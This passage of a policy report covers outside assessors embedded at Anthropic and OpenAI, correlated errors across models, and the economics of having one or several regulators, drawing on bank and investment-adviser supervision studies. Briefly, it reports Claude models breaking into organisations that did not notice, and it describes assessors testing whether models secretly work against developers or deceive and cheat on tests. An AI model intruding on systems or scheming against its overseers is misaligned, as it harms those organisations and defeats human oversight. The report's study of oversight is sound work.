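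Lawsuits come after the harm, and they require a claimant who knows that something happened. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but two of the organisations that Claude models broke into did not notice theirs, so they could not have sued until Anthropic told them. Lawsuits also work poorly for small losses. If a provider wrongly closes a translator's account and the translator loses £400 of work, a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth, and many online services' terms send such disputes to private arbitration. A state can sue on behalf of many people at once, but only where the law gives it grounds, so cases like California's depend heavily on state safety laws.

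### Assessors inside the company

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested models that companies chose to show them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often had limited access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. METR itself once said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability".

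Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access similar to its staff's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring them in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Negotiations then turned to what the assessors could publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. The companies feared that assessors would pass secrets to rivals, and one proposal was for company employees to watch them work.

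Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can question these in public without revealing what was removed.

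Anthropic does not give METR access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of its models. Withholding customer data protects privacy, but it also prevents METR from checking customers' records to see whether Anthropic treats a large client more leniently than a student.

Other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level of access at which evaluators would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

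OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. The company allows them to publish independently but keeps the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Two of the assessors published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Zvi Mowshowitz compares all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

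| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves whom they interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | One training run; a second, broader assessment still needs agreement on its scope |
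| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating | Six weeks; Transluce may publish nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's access is also restricted. If an engineer told someone from Apollo over lunch that staff often switch off a safety monitor, Apollo could not publish that unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having such a conversation with an engineer who is not on the approved list, so the conversation cannot be private. No assessor can read the company's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's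 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Staff may have another reason to keep quiet. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason concerned improper information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. All three now say that OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. They may be biased against their former employer, and the firings may have been justified. Even so, an engineer deciding whether to speak to an assessor has likely heard about the firings.

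The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit on Transluce's work, because outsiders cannot test those models themselves. The findings will still reach people outside management, since Transluce will send its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there too. Directors who doubted an executive's account would now have an outside report to rely on, which the directors of 2023 lacked.

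Some evaluators also depend on the provider for money. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR runs on donations and takes no fees, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment either.

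OpenAI's arrangements with outside assessors will end unless they are renewed. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a longer assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. A company that disliked a report could drag out the next negotiation or pick another assessor. Ending outside assessment altogether would be more embarrassing, since both companies publicly promised it under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An assessor with a legal right of entry would not have to rely on a company's wish to avoid embarrassment, and this is the starting point for proposals to license auditors.

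METR's work at Anthropic shows that assessors can improve detection. They also make a company explain itself to someone who can recognise a bad answer, but they cannot fine the company, stop a model's release or restore a customer's account.

### One model behind many decisions

When many organisations rent the same model, a single fault can affect decisions at all of them without any of them looking careless. Suppose three employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the programs' mistakes are unrelated, all three employers will reject about 10 in every 10,000 qualified people. If the employers use the same model with the same instructions, that number could be close to 1,000. An auditor who checked only one employer would find the same error rate in both cases.

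Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

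This weakens the case for breaking up providers, because ten companies that train on much the same text might still reject the same applicant. Second opinions can fail for the same reason. A patient who doubts an AI's reading of her scan may go to another hospital, whose model makes the same mistake and seems to confirm it. Assessors face this problem too, since they increasingly use AI to read the records they collect, and a model from the company under investigation may overlook the behaviour they are looking for.

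One advantage of a shared fault is that a single repair can fix it everywhere. If thousands of employers rent one model and its maker learns that it marks down applicants with career gaps, the maker can correct it for all of them. If each employer had trained its own model, someone would have to find the fault in each one separately.

### Are a few large providers easier to audit and sue?

Competent assessors are scarce. If 10,000 hospitals each ran their own model, a team of six, each inspecting one hospital a day, would need more than six years to visit them all. In early 2026, METR took about a month to study the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) explains that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning. Concentration also helps lawyers. California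 can put 80 alleged incidents in one case against a company that has an address, a legal department and enough money to pay damages. A fraud ring running an open-weight model may have none of these.

Concentration mostly makes it easier to find the right company and learn what it did. A provider's size makes it worth auditing but also gives it power over the auditor. If only a few companies build frontier models, an assessor that offends one of them may lose a large share of its possible work. Companies have also discussed barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would tie assessors more closely to their host.

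Punishing a large provider is also harder. If one hospital's own model misreads scans, a health authority can order the hospital to switch it off that afternoon, which will disrupt its radiologists' work for about a week. If a provider's model misreads scans in 10,000 hospitals, the same order would disrupt all of them at once, so the authority might reasonably leave the model running while the provider works on a fix.

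## When is one regulator better than several, in theory?

The outside assessors that AI companies let in cannot fine a company or stop a release. Governments can, but they must first decide which body should do it and whether there should be more than one. Economists and political scientists studied the choice between one regulator and several long before AI, mostly for banks, utilities and government departments, and found good arguments on both sides.

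"Several regulators" can mean three things. A government can divide the companies among its regulators, so that each company still has only one. It can let each company choose its regulator. Or it can give two regulators authority over the same company. If one regulator would catch 90% of a company's violations and another would catch 50%, a company that can choose will pick the second. A company that has to answer to both gets away with a violation only if both miss it, which happens 5% of the time if they work independently. So an argument against letting companies choose doesn't apply to overlapping authority.

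### What one regulator does better

Every regulator needs lawyers, secure computers and experts who can judge whether a company's safety tests are valid. Those experts are scarce. If a government can hire only 30 of them, a single agency could assign ten to one developer, while six agencies with five each might struggle to read that developer's documents.

A single regulator also sees more of each company. An AI provider might tell a medical regulator that a hospital's instructions caused its model's mistakes, and tell a banking regulator that a bank's instructions did. Each explanation is plausible alone, but someone who read both would suspect the model. Fraccaroli's *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans* describes a real version of this advantage in bank supervision. A central bank that supervises banks has full and timely information about them, so when one asks for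 an emergency loan, the central bank can tell whether it is short of cash or insolvent.

Forum shopping does the most damage when regulators want to attract companies, for example because company fees fund them. A strict regulator then loses income and influence as companies leave, which discourages other regulators from being strict. Economists have tested for this effect by studying American banks and investment advisers that moved between state and federal supervisors.

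If there is only one regulator, companies cannot choose who oversees them, at least within one country. The same is true if there are two regulators and no company can avoid either. VoxEU's *Should Europe reconsider its supervisory governance?* recommends that one body oversee individual banks and another the financial system as a whole. It argues that banks could not exploit competition between the two because their jobs would differ.

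Having only one regulator also makes it easier to know whom to blame. Gersen (2011) notes in *Designing Agencies* that citizens then know where to complain, and which agency to complain about to their representatives. When regulators share oversight, the problem of many hands can arise among them too. If an AI system harms patients, the health regulator can say that the AI regulator was responsible for the model, and the AI regulator can say that it was not responsible for hospitals.

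Centralisation has costs apart from the risk of concentrating power. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, notes that a central supervisor may be less specialised than local ones and is further from the firms. Many central bodies deal with the distance by relying on local inspectors, so they may know only what those inspectors find out. Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017) model this arrangement in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* and conclude that standards become tougher, but that local supervisors may collect either more or less information, depending partly on how far their aims differ from the centre's.

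### Redundancy

For most of the twentieth century, experts on public administration treated duplication as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau challenged this view in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969). He drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's finding that a machine with enough spare parts can be more reliable than any one of its parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's summary that reliability grows geometrically while the number of spare parts grows arithmetically. If each overseer misses one violation in ten, two together miss one in a hundred and three miss one in a thousand.

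A process without backups fails if any step fails. If each of 100 steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 37% of the time. An AI regulator has a short process of this kind if it relies on a company to log an incident, an engineer to report it, an inspector to read the report and a manager to act.

A second overseer can also show that the first is doing badly. Acquisition Talk gives the example of rocket launches, for which the US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million on average. No one knew that a launch to low orbit could cost less than $100 million until SpaceX had built its own rocket. Similarly, a legislature with one AI regulator has nothing to compare it with. If that regulator finds three violations in a year, the legislature can't use another regulator's findings to judge whether it missed any.

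All of this depends on the overseers failing independently. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, explains the usual comparison with aircraft, which can often fly on one engine but carry two or more. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Jakarta. The ash clogged and stopped all four engines, so the spares were no help. The engines restarted once the plane had dropped out of the cloud, and the crew landed safely.

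Two AI regulators could fail together. They might both depend on records that the company selects, or use the same AI model to read them. Kim and colleagues found that even different models tend to share mistakes. It helps if the overseers work differently. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012), a paper on military planning, distinguishes kinds of redundancy partly by whether the units are identical. The United States can launch nuclear weapons from bombers, submarines and silos, so a fault in one method need not affect the others. One overseer that tests models and another that interviews staff would offer similar protection.

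### Why separation makes collusion harder

Overseers can fail through regulatory capture as well as through honest mistakes, and capture seldom requires a bribe. An inspector may hope for a job at the company, depend on it for information, or work for a minister who wants the company to succeed.

The best-known argument for splitting a regulator to prevent collusion is Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). In their model, the regulators are self-interested, and each can hide what it finds in exchange for a favour. The government cannot see the evidence, but it can make honest reporting more rewarding than silence, and the model concerns how much that costs.

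A hypothetical water company knows that its pipes and its treatment works are both cheap to run, but it wants the government to think both are expensive so that it can charge more. The company makes an extra £7 million a year if the government learns the truth about neither, £2 million if the government learns about one, and nothing extra if the government learns about both.

If a single regulator inspects the whole company and finds both facts, its silence is worth £7 million to the company, and the regulator can ask for almost that much. To keep it honest, the government has to make reporting worth at least £7 million to the regulator, through pay, promotions or a bigger budget.

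Now suppose one regulator inspects the pipes and another inspects the works, and neither tells the other what they find. The pipe inspector's silence is worth £5 million to the company if the truth about the works stays hidden, but only £2 million if it comes out. He doesn't know which is the case, and the company may refuse if he asks for more than £2 million, so that is the largest bribe he can safely ask for. The inspector at the works is in the same position. The government can therefore keep both honest with rewards worth £4 million in total instead of £7 million.

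The saving comes from the inspectors' limited knowledge of each other. If they shared a database or talked regularly, they could work out what their silence was worth to the company and bargain as one. Sharing information therefore helps regulators understand a company but also helps them sell their silence. The result also assumes that each regulator asks only for a favour that the company would grant whatever its situation. It may not hold if a regulator is willing to risk refusal by asking for more.

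In *Supervision architecture and regulatory capture*, a set of slides based on joint work, Boyer (2013) applies the model to banks and concludes that using two self-interested supervisors instead of one never makes the public worse off on average. The comparison leaves out the cost of running a second supervisor and the chance that a single supervisor would get better information, which Boyer mentions only as possible extensions.

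A regulator can also be split by time. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares one agency that inspects a firm before an accident and investigates afterwards with two agencies that do one job each. A single agency has a long relationship with the firm, so the two can spread favours over many occasions, which makes them harder to notice. If the jobs are separate, an inspector who ignores a fault risks an accident investigator later discovering both the fault and the deal. In this model, separation makes investigations after accidents more frequent and inspections beforehand more useful.

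For many years, Canada's Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and air traffic control, and investigated crashes. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board for investigations. An AI regulator that approved models before release and then investigated accidents would have the same conflict of interest, because finding a model unsafe would also mean finding that the regulator should not have approved it.

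The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argue that a firm may pay more in bribes if it needs approval from several corrupt officials instead of one, because each may demand a bribe without caring how much the others take. Hiriart and colleagues reply that this argument treats the sum available for bribes as fixed and ignores what a government could do to prevent bribery. They add that it might still be convincing in countries with weak institutions.

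The second overseer does not have to be another state agency. In Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), a regulator may side with the industry, but public hearings let watchdog groups try to change the regulator's proposed rules. How well that works depends on how effective the groups are, and a campaign group with three staff would struggle to dispute an AI company's account of its own model.

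There is some evidence that splitting supervision matters most where capture is likely. Fraccaroli studied bank supervision in 116 countries between 1970 and 2016, using the share of loans that borrowers were failing to repay as a sign of banks' risk-taking. Overall, the arrangement of supervisors made no significant difference. But in countries with a high risk of capture, banks had significantly fewer bad loans when a central bank and a separate agency shared supervision.

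These results need some caution because Fraccaroli estimated the risk of capture from an index of perceived corruption, which measures much more than the behaviour of bank supervisors. Only 13% of the countries shared supervision in 2016, and they may differ from the others in ways that also affect bad loans. Fraccaroli took care not to count arrangements that were shared only on paper. For example, France has a separate supervisory authority, but the governor of its central bank chairs it, so Fraccaroli classed France as having a single supervisor.

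The usual alternative to a second regulator is to protect the one regulator better, with secure funding, fixed terms for its leaders and a duty to report. This may not be enough. According to VoxEU, the 2008 financial crisis severely hit 11 of the 15 countries that scored highest on such safeguards for bank supervisors. This doesn't show that the safeguards did harm, because rich countries with large banks that took more risks may have both scored well on paper and been more exposed. But banks could still get into serious trouble despite the safeguards.

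### What overlap costs

A company with two regulators may have to answer the same question twice, in different formats and by different deadlines. Xiong, Wang and colleagues found in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* that overlapping agencies raised compliance costs for contractors in China's public–private partnerships. A large AI provider can hire more lawyers, but a start-up may have to take engineers off safety work to handle the duplicate paperwork.

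The regulators may also contradict each other. In a 1991 case, the US Secretary of Labor and a review commission disagreed about how to interpret a workplace safety law they both had duties under. The Supreme Court had to decide which reading counted, and chose the Secretary's. A company that receives conflicting orders can at least raise the conflict in court, but there may be nothing to challenge when neither regulator acts.

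Gersen points out that agencies don't always want more authority. The US Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it had no power to regulate tobacco, and the Environmental Protection Agency said the same about greenhouse gases. If several agencies could regulate AI companions for lonely teenagers, each might prefer to leave such a controversial subject to the others.

Even willing overseers may do less work because they expect others to do it. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* analyses several legislative overseers watching one agency. Audits are expensive, and the other overseers learn some of what each audit finds, so each is tempted to wait for somebody else's. At some audit costs, they monitor less than would be best for them as a group. This suggests a problem for regulators who plan to share everything they find.

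Whether overlap between agencies helps depends on how closely their aims match the legislature's. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that decide how hard to work, knowing that others have the same task. According to Gersen's summary, overlap brings the outcome closer to the legislature's aims when the agencies want something quite different from what the legislature wants. When they want much the same thing, they leave the work to one another, and overlap makes the outcome worse. The threat of abolition can also get good work out of agencies whose aims differ sharply from the legislature's.

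Adding overseers can also create dangers. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argues that extra guards could make a nuclear plant less secure. Any new guard might be a thief's accomplice, guards may relax because others are on duty, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of these three worries.

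Bunn's *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* replies that such arguments show only that the size of the guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. It holds this view even though there is evidence of similar problems at some American nuclear plants. An AI regulator with a copy of a developer's unreleased model would be like an added guard, because spies could steal the model from the regulator too.

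Existing overlap between regulators is poor evidence for or against having several, because few governments planned it. More than a dozen federal agencies share responsibility for food safety in the United States. Doran argues that this kind of duplication arises "by accident rather than by design", as committees in Congress protect and extend their own jurisdiction. Nobody asked whether the agencies would fail independently or whether the extra reliability was worth the money.

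### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. A government has a budget of 3 for overseeing an AI company and divides it equally among its overseers. Each overseer costs 0.5 to run before it does any work. An honest overseer with m left for inspections detects a violation with probability 1−e^(−m). Spending on inspections therefore has diminishing returns. The first unit of money raises the chance of detection from zero to 63%, and another 1.5 units raise it only to 92%. The company captures each overseer with probability c, and a captured overseer reports nothing.

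A single overseer has 2.5 left for inspections, so it detects a violation with probability (1−c)(1−e^(−2.5)). With two overseers, each has a budget of 1.5 and only 1 left for inspections, so each detects the violation with probability q = (1−c)(1−e^(−1)). Both miss it with probability (1−q)², so at least one detects it with probability 1−(1−q)².

| Chance of capture, c | One overseer | Two, with independent capture | Two, always captured together |
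|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| 0.10 | 0.826 | 0.814 | 0.778 |
| 0.30 | 0.643 | 0.689 | 0.605 |
| 0.50 | 0.459 | 0.532 | 0.432 |

A single overseer does better when capture is unlikely, because the government pays the running cost only once. Two do better once c, the chance of capture, rises above about 0.13, because the company has to capture both to be safe. If capturing one overseer automatically captures the other, a single overseer does better at every level of c, because the second adds another running cost and no protection.

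Adding overseers can make detection less likely. With three, each would have only 0.5 left for inspections, and at c = 0.30 they would detect the violation with probability 0.620, lower than with one or two.

The running cost would come from regulators' accounts and include rent, legal staff, secure computers and anything else an agency pays for before it inspects anyone. Britain merged its financial regulators and later split the merged agency, so its experience could show how much of this cost a merger saves. The size of the cost matters because two overseers would do better whenever there was any risk of capture if running one cost nothing, while a single overseer would do better at every value of c if it cost 1 instead of 0.5.

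The size of the budget is a political decision. Doubling it to 6 would make two overseers better once c exceeded about 0.003, because a single overseer would already detect nearly everything it could and gain little from the extra money. A government that can pay for plenty of expertise therefore has a much stronger case for two regulators than a government that can barely staff one.

A government could learn how quickly detection rises with spending by giving two teams the same company records and comparing what they find. Suppose one team finds 40 violations, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's violations, so it probably found about half of all violations. That suggests a total of about 60, of which the two teams together missed about 10. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently. If both overlook the same things,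 the true total is higher.

The chance of capture is the hardest number to measure. A researcher could count how many of a regulator's staff later work for the companies they inspected, check who pays for the regulator and who can dismiss its leaders, and use past inquiries to see how often the regulator knew about a problem and kept quiet.

The same inquiries would help show whether capture spreads from one regulator to another. Two agencies whose heads answer to the same minister are more likely to be captured together than an agency and a court. Suppose that in some cases a single event, such as an order from that minister, determines whether both are captured, and in the rest each is captured or not independently. At c = 0.30, two overseers are still better than one as long as a single event determines the outcome in fewer than about 56% of cases.

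The example assumes that each of two overseers works as hard as one would alone. If each inspected 15% less because it relied on the other, the advantage of having two at c = 0.30 would disappear.

The example also leaves out false alarms. If each overseer wrongly accuses an innocent company 5% of the time, at least one of two independent overseers will do so nearly 10% of the time. That may be acceptable if an accusation leads only to a second look, but not if it takes a medical system offline.

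The example also leaves out sanctions, although detecting a violation is only the first step in holding a company accountable. A large regulator may have the money for a five-year court case against a company worth a trillion dollars, while two small ones may both have to settle. But if either of two regulators can impose a penalty, the company cannot escape by persuading just one of them to drop the case.

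Finally, the example treats the chance of capture, c, as fixed and does not include oversight of the regulator itself. A parliament that questions a single regulator every month might lower c enough to make a second regulator unnecessary, but it would need some way to learn what the regulator had left out. When two regulators cover the same company, a report from one can reveal what the other omitted. With only one, parliament may not find out until there is a leak or an accident.

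## What happened when the same firms were moved between central and local overseers?

Theory doesn't establish whether central overseers are stricter or better informed than local ones. The best evidence comes from cases where the overseer changed while the firms and the rules stayed much the same. American finance, European banking and Chinese air pollution all provide such cases, and in each the central overseer was stricter or got more honest information than the local ones.

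That could happen for several reasons. A central body might do better because it sees every firm at once. It might have more money and better staff, in which case a government could get the same result by funding its local regulators better. Or it might be further from the local people who lose out when a regulator is strict, such as a bank's employees or the mayor of a factory town.

### Financial advisers who moved to state regulators

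In the United States, registered investment advisers recommend shares, bonds and funds, and have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first. Before 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, oversaw all but the smallest of these firms. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added hedge funds to the SEC's responsibilities. To free up SEC staff, Congress transferred advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million to state regulators from January 2012. The advisers' duties to clients did not change. Congress reused a threshold from a 1996 law that had moved midsize advisers in the opposite direction, so it did not choose these firms for being good or bad.

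Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, followed almost 90,000 individual advisers from 2009 to 2014 and recorded whether a client complained about each of them in each year. Complaints were falling everywhere as the financial crisis receded. The share of advisers who received at least one fell from 1.69% in 2009 to 0.68% in 2014, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. They instead tested whether the gap in complaints between firms that moved and firms that stayed with the SEC changed after the move.

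The largest comparison group contained firms managing up to $1 billion that had stayed with the SEC, but many of these were much bigger than the firms that moved. A narrower group included only those managing up to $300 million. The closest match was midsize firms in New York and Wyoming, which stayed with the SEC because New York did not examine advisers and Wyoming did not register them. In each comparison, complaints against the firms that moved and those that stayed followed similar trends before 2012 and then diverged.

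After the move, an adviser's yearly chance of receiving a complaint rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to advisers who stayed with the SEC. That is 30–40% of the average rate of 1.07%. Of every 1,000 advisers, about 11 would receive a complaint in an average year, and the move added three or four. The increase varied with the subject of the complaint:

| What the client alleged | Average yearly chance | Relative rise after the move, in percentage points |
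|---|---|---|
| Breach of the duty to put clients first | 0.41% | 0.12 |
| Misrepresentation of important facts | 0.97% | 0.31 |
| Losses of at least $10,000 | 0.67% | 0.28 |
| Losses of at least $100,000 | 0.27% | 0.15 |
| Fraud | 0.16% | 0.02 (not statistically significant) |
| Excessive trading to earn commission | 0.17% | 0.02 (not statistically significant) |

Advisers seem to have become more careless, or more willing to let their own interests affect their advice, but not much more likely to commit outright fraud. The last row, excessive trading, serves as a check because it is mainly an offence of brokers, whose regulator did not change. A large rise there would have suggested that something other than the move was responsible.

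Charoenwong and colleagues found evidence against two explanations for the rise in complaints that would not imply worse conduct by advisers. The first is that keen state regulators encouraged clients to come forward. If so, complaints should have risen most in states with the strongest regulators, but they rose most where regulators had fewer staff per adviser, lower salaries and slower budget growth. In the quarter of states where the regulator's budget had grown most, complaints largely did not rise. The second explanation is that clients who distrusted the new regulator watched their advisers more closely. But almost the whole increase came from firms whose clients were mostly not wealthy, and those clients were probably the least likely to notice that the regulator had changed.

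The results for poorly funded states suggest that Congress both changed who oversaw the advisers and reduced the money available to oversee each one. State regulators collected more in registration fees after the move, but the fees went to the state, and most governors did not raise the regulators' budgets. If a state AI regulator took over hundreds of companies without a larger budget, it would probably do worse than a federal agency, whether or not central oversight is better in itself.

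Charoenwong and colleagues don't know whether the average state regulator would match the SEC if it had the same resources. The SEC may have economies of scale. Its workload also changed, because it lost more than 2,000 midsize advisers and gained hedge funds, so Charoenwong and colleagues treat the size of the gap as suggestive.

Complaints rose more at branches more than 50 miles from the state regulator's office, probably because those branches cost more to visit. Some policymakers had expected state regulators to try harder because they served local people. Being near a firm makes monitoring easier, but it didn't make up for the lack of money.

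### Advisers who changed regulators themselves

When oversight weakened, advisers with past complaints accounted for most of the rise among people at the same firm. Dismissal often doesn't keep such people out of the industry. Charoenwong and colleagues cite research by Egan, Matvos and Seru, who found that 44% of brokers dismissed for misconduct had another job in the industry within a year.

Unlike the midsize advisers, some advisers choose their regulator. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, found that some individual advisers with records of misconduct left one regulatory regime and kept giving financial advice under a less demanding one, such as state insurance regulation. An AI company might do something similar if it withdrew a model from medical use after complaints and sold it for screening job applicants, which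 a different agency oversees.

A single regulator would close that route, but so would a shared public register, or a ban that every regulator had to enforce.

### Banks that federal and state examiners took turns to inspect

American banks can also choose their regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings banks, after its previous federal regulators became more critical of its property valuations and of a risky type of mortgage. If Countrywide then did badly, it would be hard to say how much was the new regulator's fault, because the problems that led Countrywide to switch might also have caused the bad results.

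*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied banks that could not choose which supervisor would examine them next. A bank with a state charter has both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After Congress passed a law in 1994 to cut paperwork, the two supervisors took turns examining most of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. The schedule didn't depend on how well a bank was doing, so on average federal and state examiners saw the same banks in the same condition.

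Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) overall and on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore got worse when federal examiners came and partly recovered when state examiners did. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

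Banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits while a federal regulator was in charge, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due.

Stricter ratings are not necessarily better. Agarwal and colleagues found that in states whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones, more banks failed, banks had repaid less of their bailout money, and troubled banks' assets sold at larger discounts. This comparison between states can't prove that leniency caused these losses. Among individual banks, a wide gap between federal and state ratings predicted that a bank would later become a "problem bank". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a problem bank is one that supervisors have rated 4 or 5, so ratings are partly predicting later ratings.

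To find out why state examiners were more lenient, Agarwal and colleagues looked at how the gap between federal and state ratings varied with different factors. The table shows how much the gap widened when each factor changed by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

| Change | How much wider the gap became |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% |
| Larger bank | About 30% |
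| Lower-quality state examiners | About 25% |
| Slower growth in local house prices | About 20% |
| Less spending on training examiners | About 10% |

Local unemployment had the largest effect, which suggests that distance from local interests matters. A state examiner who downgrades a struggling bank during a recession may reduce jobs and lending in the state, while a federal examiner may care more about the stability of the whole system. The effect of bank size could have several causes, since large banks employ more people, pay higher fees to the state and are harder to understand.

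States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were less lenient, but the number of examiners per bank and the budget per dollar of bank assets made no clear difference. An AI regulator might similarly gain more from a few people who can judge a safety test than from a larger staff without that skill.

Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Examiners were stricter in states where they more often went on to jobs in finance. The researchers treat those moves as a sign that examiners were good. But banks may also like to hire examiners who have shown they can find problems, which would give examiners a reason to be strict.

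Every bank in the rotation had both a state and a federal supervisor throughout, so the results can't show what would happen if a government abolished either.

The start of the rotation is the study's closest test of that question. Before it, federal and state supervisors both oversaw each bank in every period. Afterwards, some banks went from a federal examination every year to one every second year. Compared with similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed, these banks received better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Supervision thus became more lenient when the two regulators stopped overlapping. That fits the case for redundancy, but the cause could equally be that the stricter regulator visited half as often. Either way, the result supports keeping a strict federal overseer involved at all times and gives no reason to remove the state one.

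### The state supervisors' reply

After reading an early draft, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors disputed the findings in a March 2012 letter to the researchers, arguing that they had misunderstood how examinations work (CSBS, 2012). It said federal and state agencies shared their conclusions and often joined each other's examinations, especially when a downgrade seemed likely, so a rating couldn't be credited to one agency alone.

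This is a fair criticism of how the study describes the process, but it doesn't explain the gap well. Two agencies that discuss a bank before rating it should give more similar ratings. Ratings still depended on which agency was leading, which suggests that the underlying disagreement was at least as large as the measured one.

CSBS also rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be correct. Examiners have to use judgement, and a state examiner may know that a local downturn is temporary or that a bank's managers have handled one before. CSBS described the "productive tension" between the two regulators as deliberate and good for the financial system. Agarwal and colleagues cannot fully answer the objection to treating harsher ratings as correct, because no outside measure shows what each bank's rating should have been.

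The objection about capture was more successful. In the January 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that regulatory capture by the industry might explain some of the leniency, and CSBS called this insulting and unsupported. The final version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, published in 2014, reported no support for the idea that regulators' self-interest was responsible. In the draft, the FDIC also made more of both the upgrades and the downgrades, as CSBS pointed out, but in the 2013 version state examiners made slightly more of the upgrades at the banks they shared with the FDIC.

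Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks, and the Federal Reserve was one of the supervisors they compared. That is a reason for other researchers to check the result, though the rotation schedule left the original four little room to choose a comparison favorable to the Federal Reserve.

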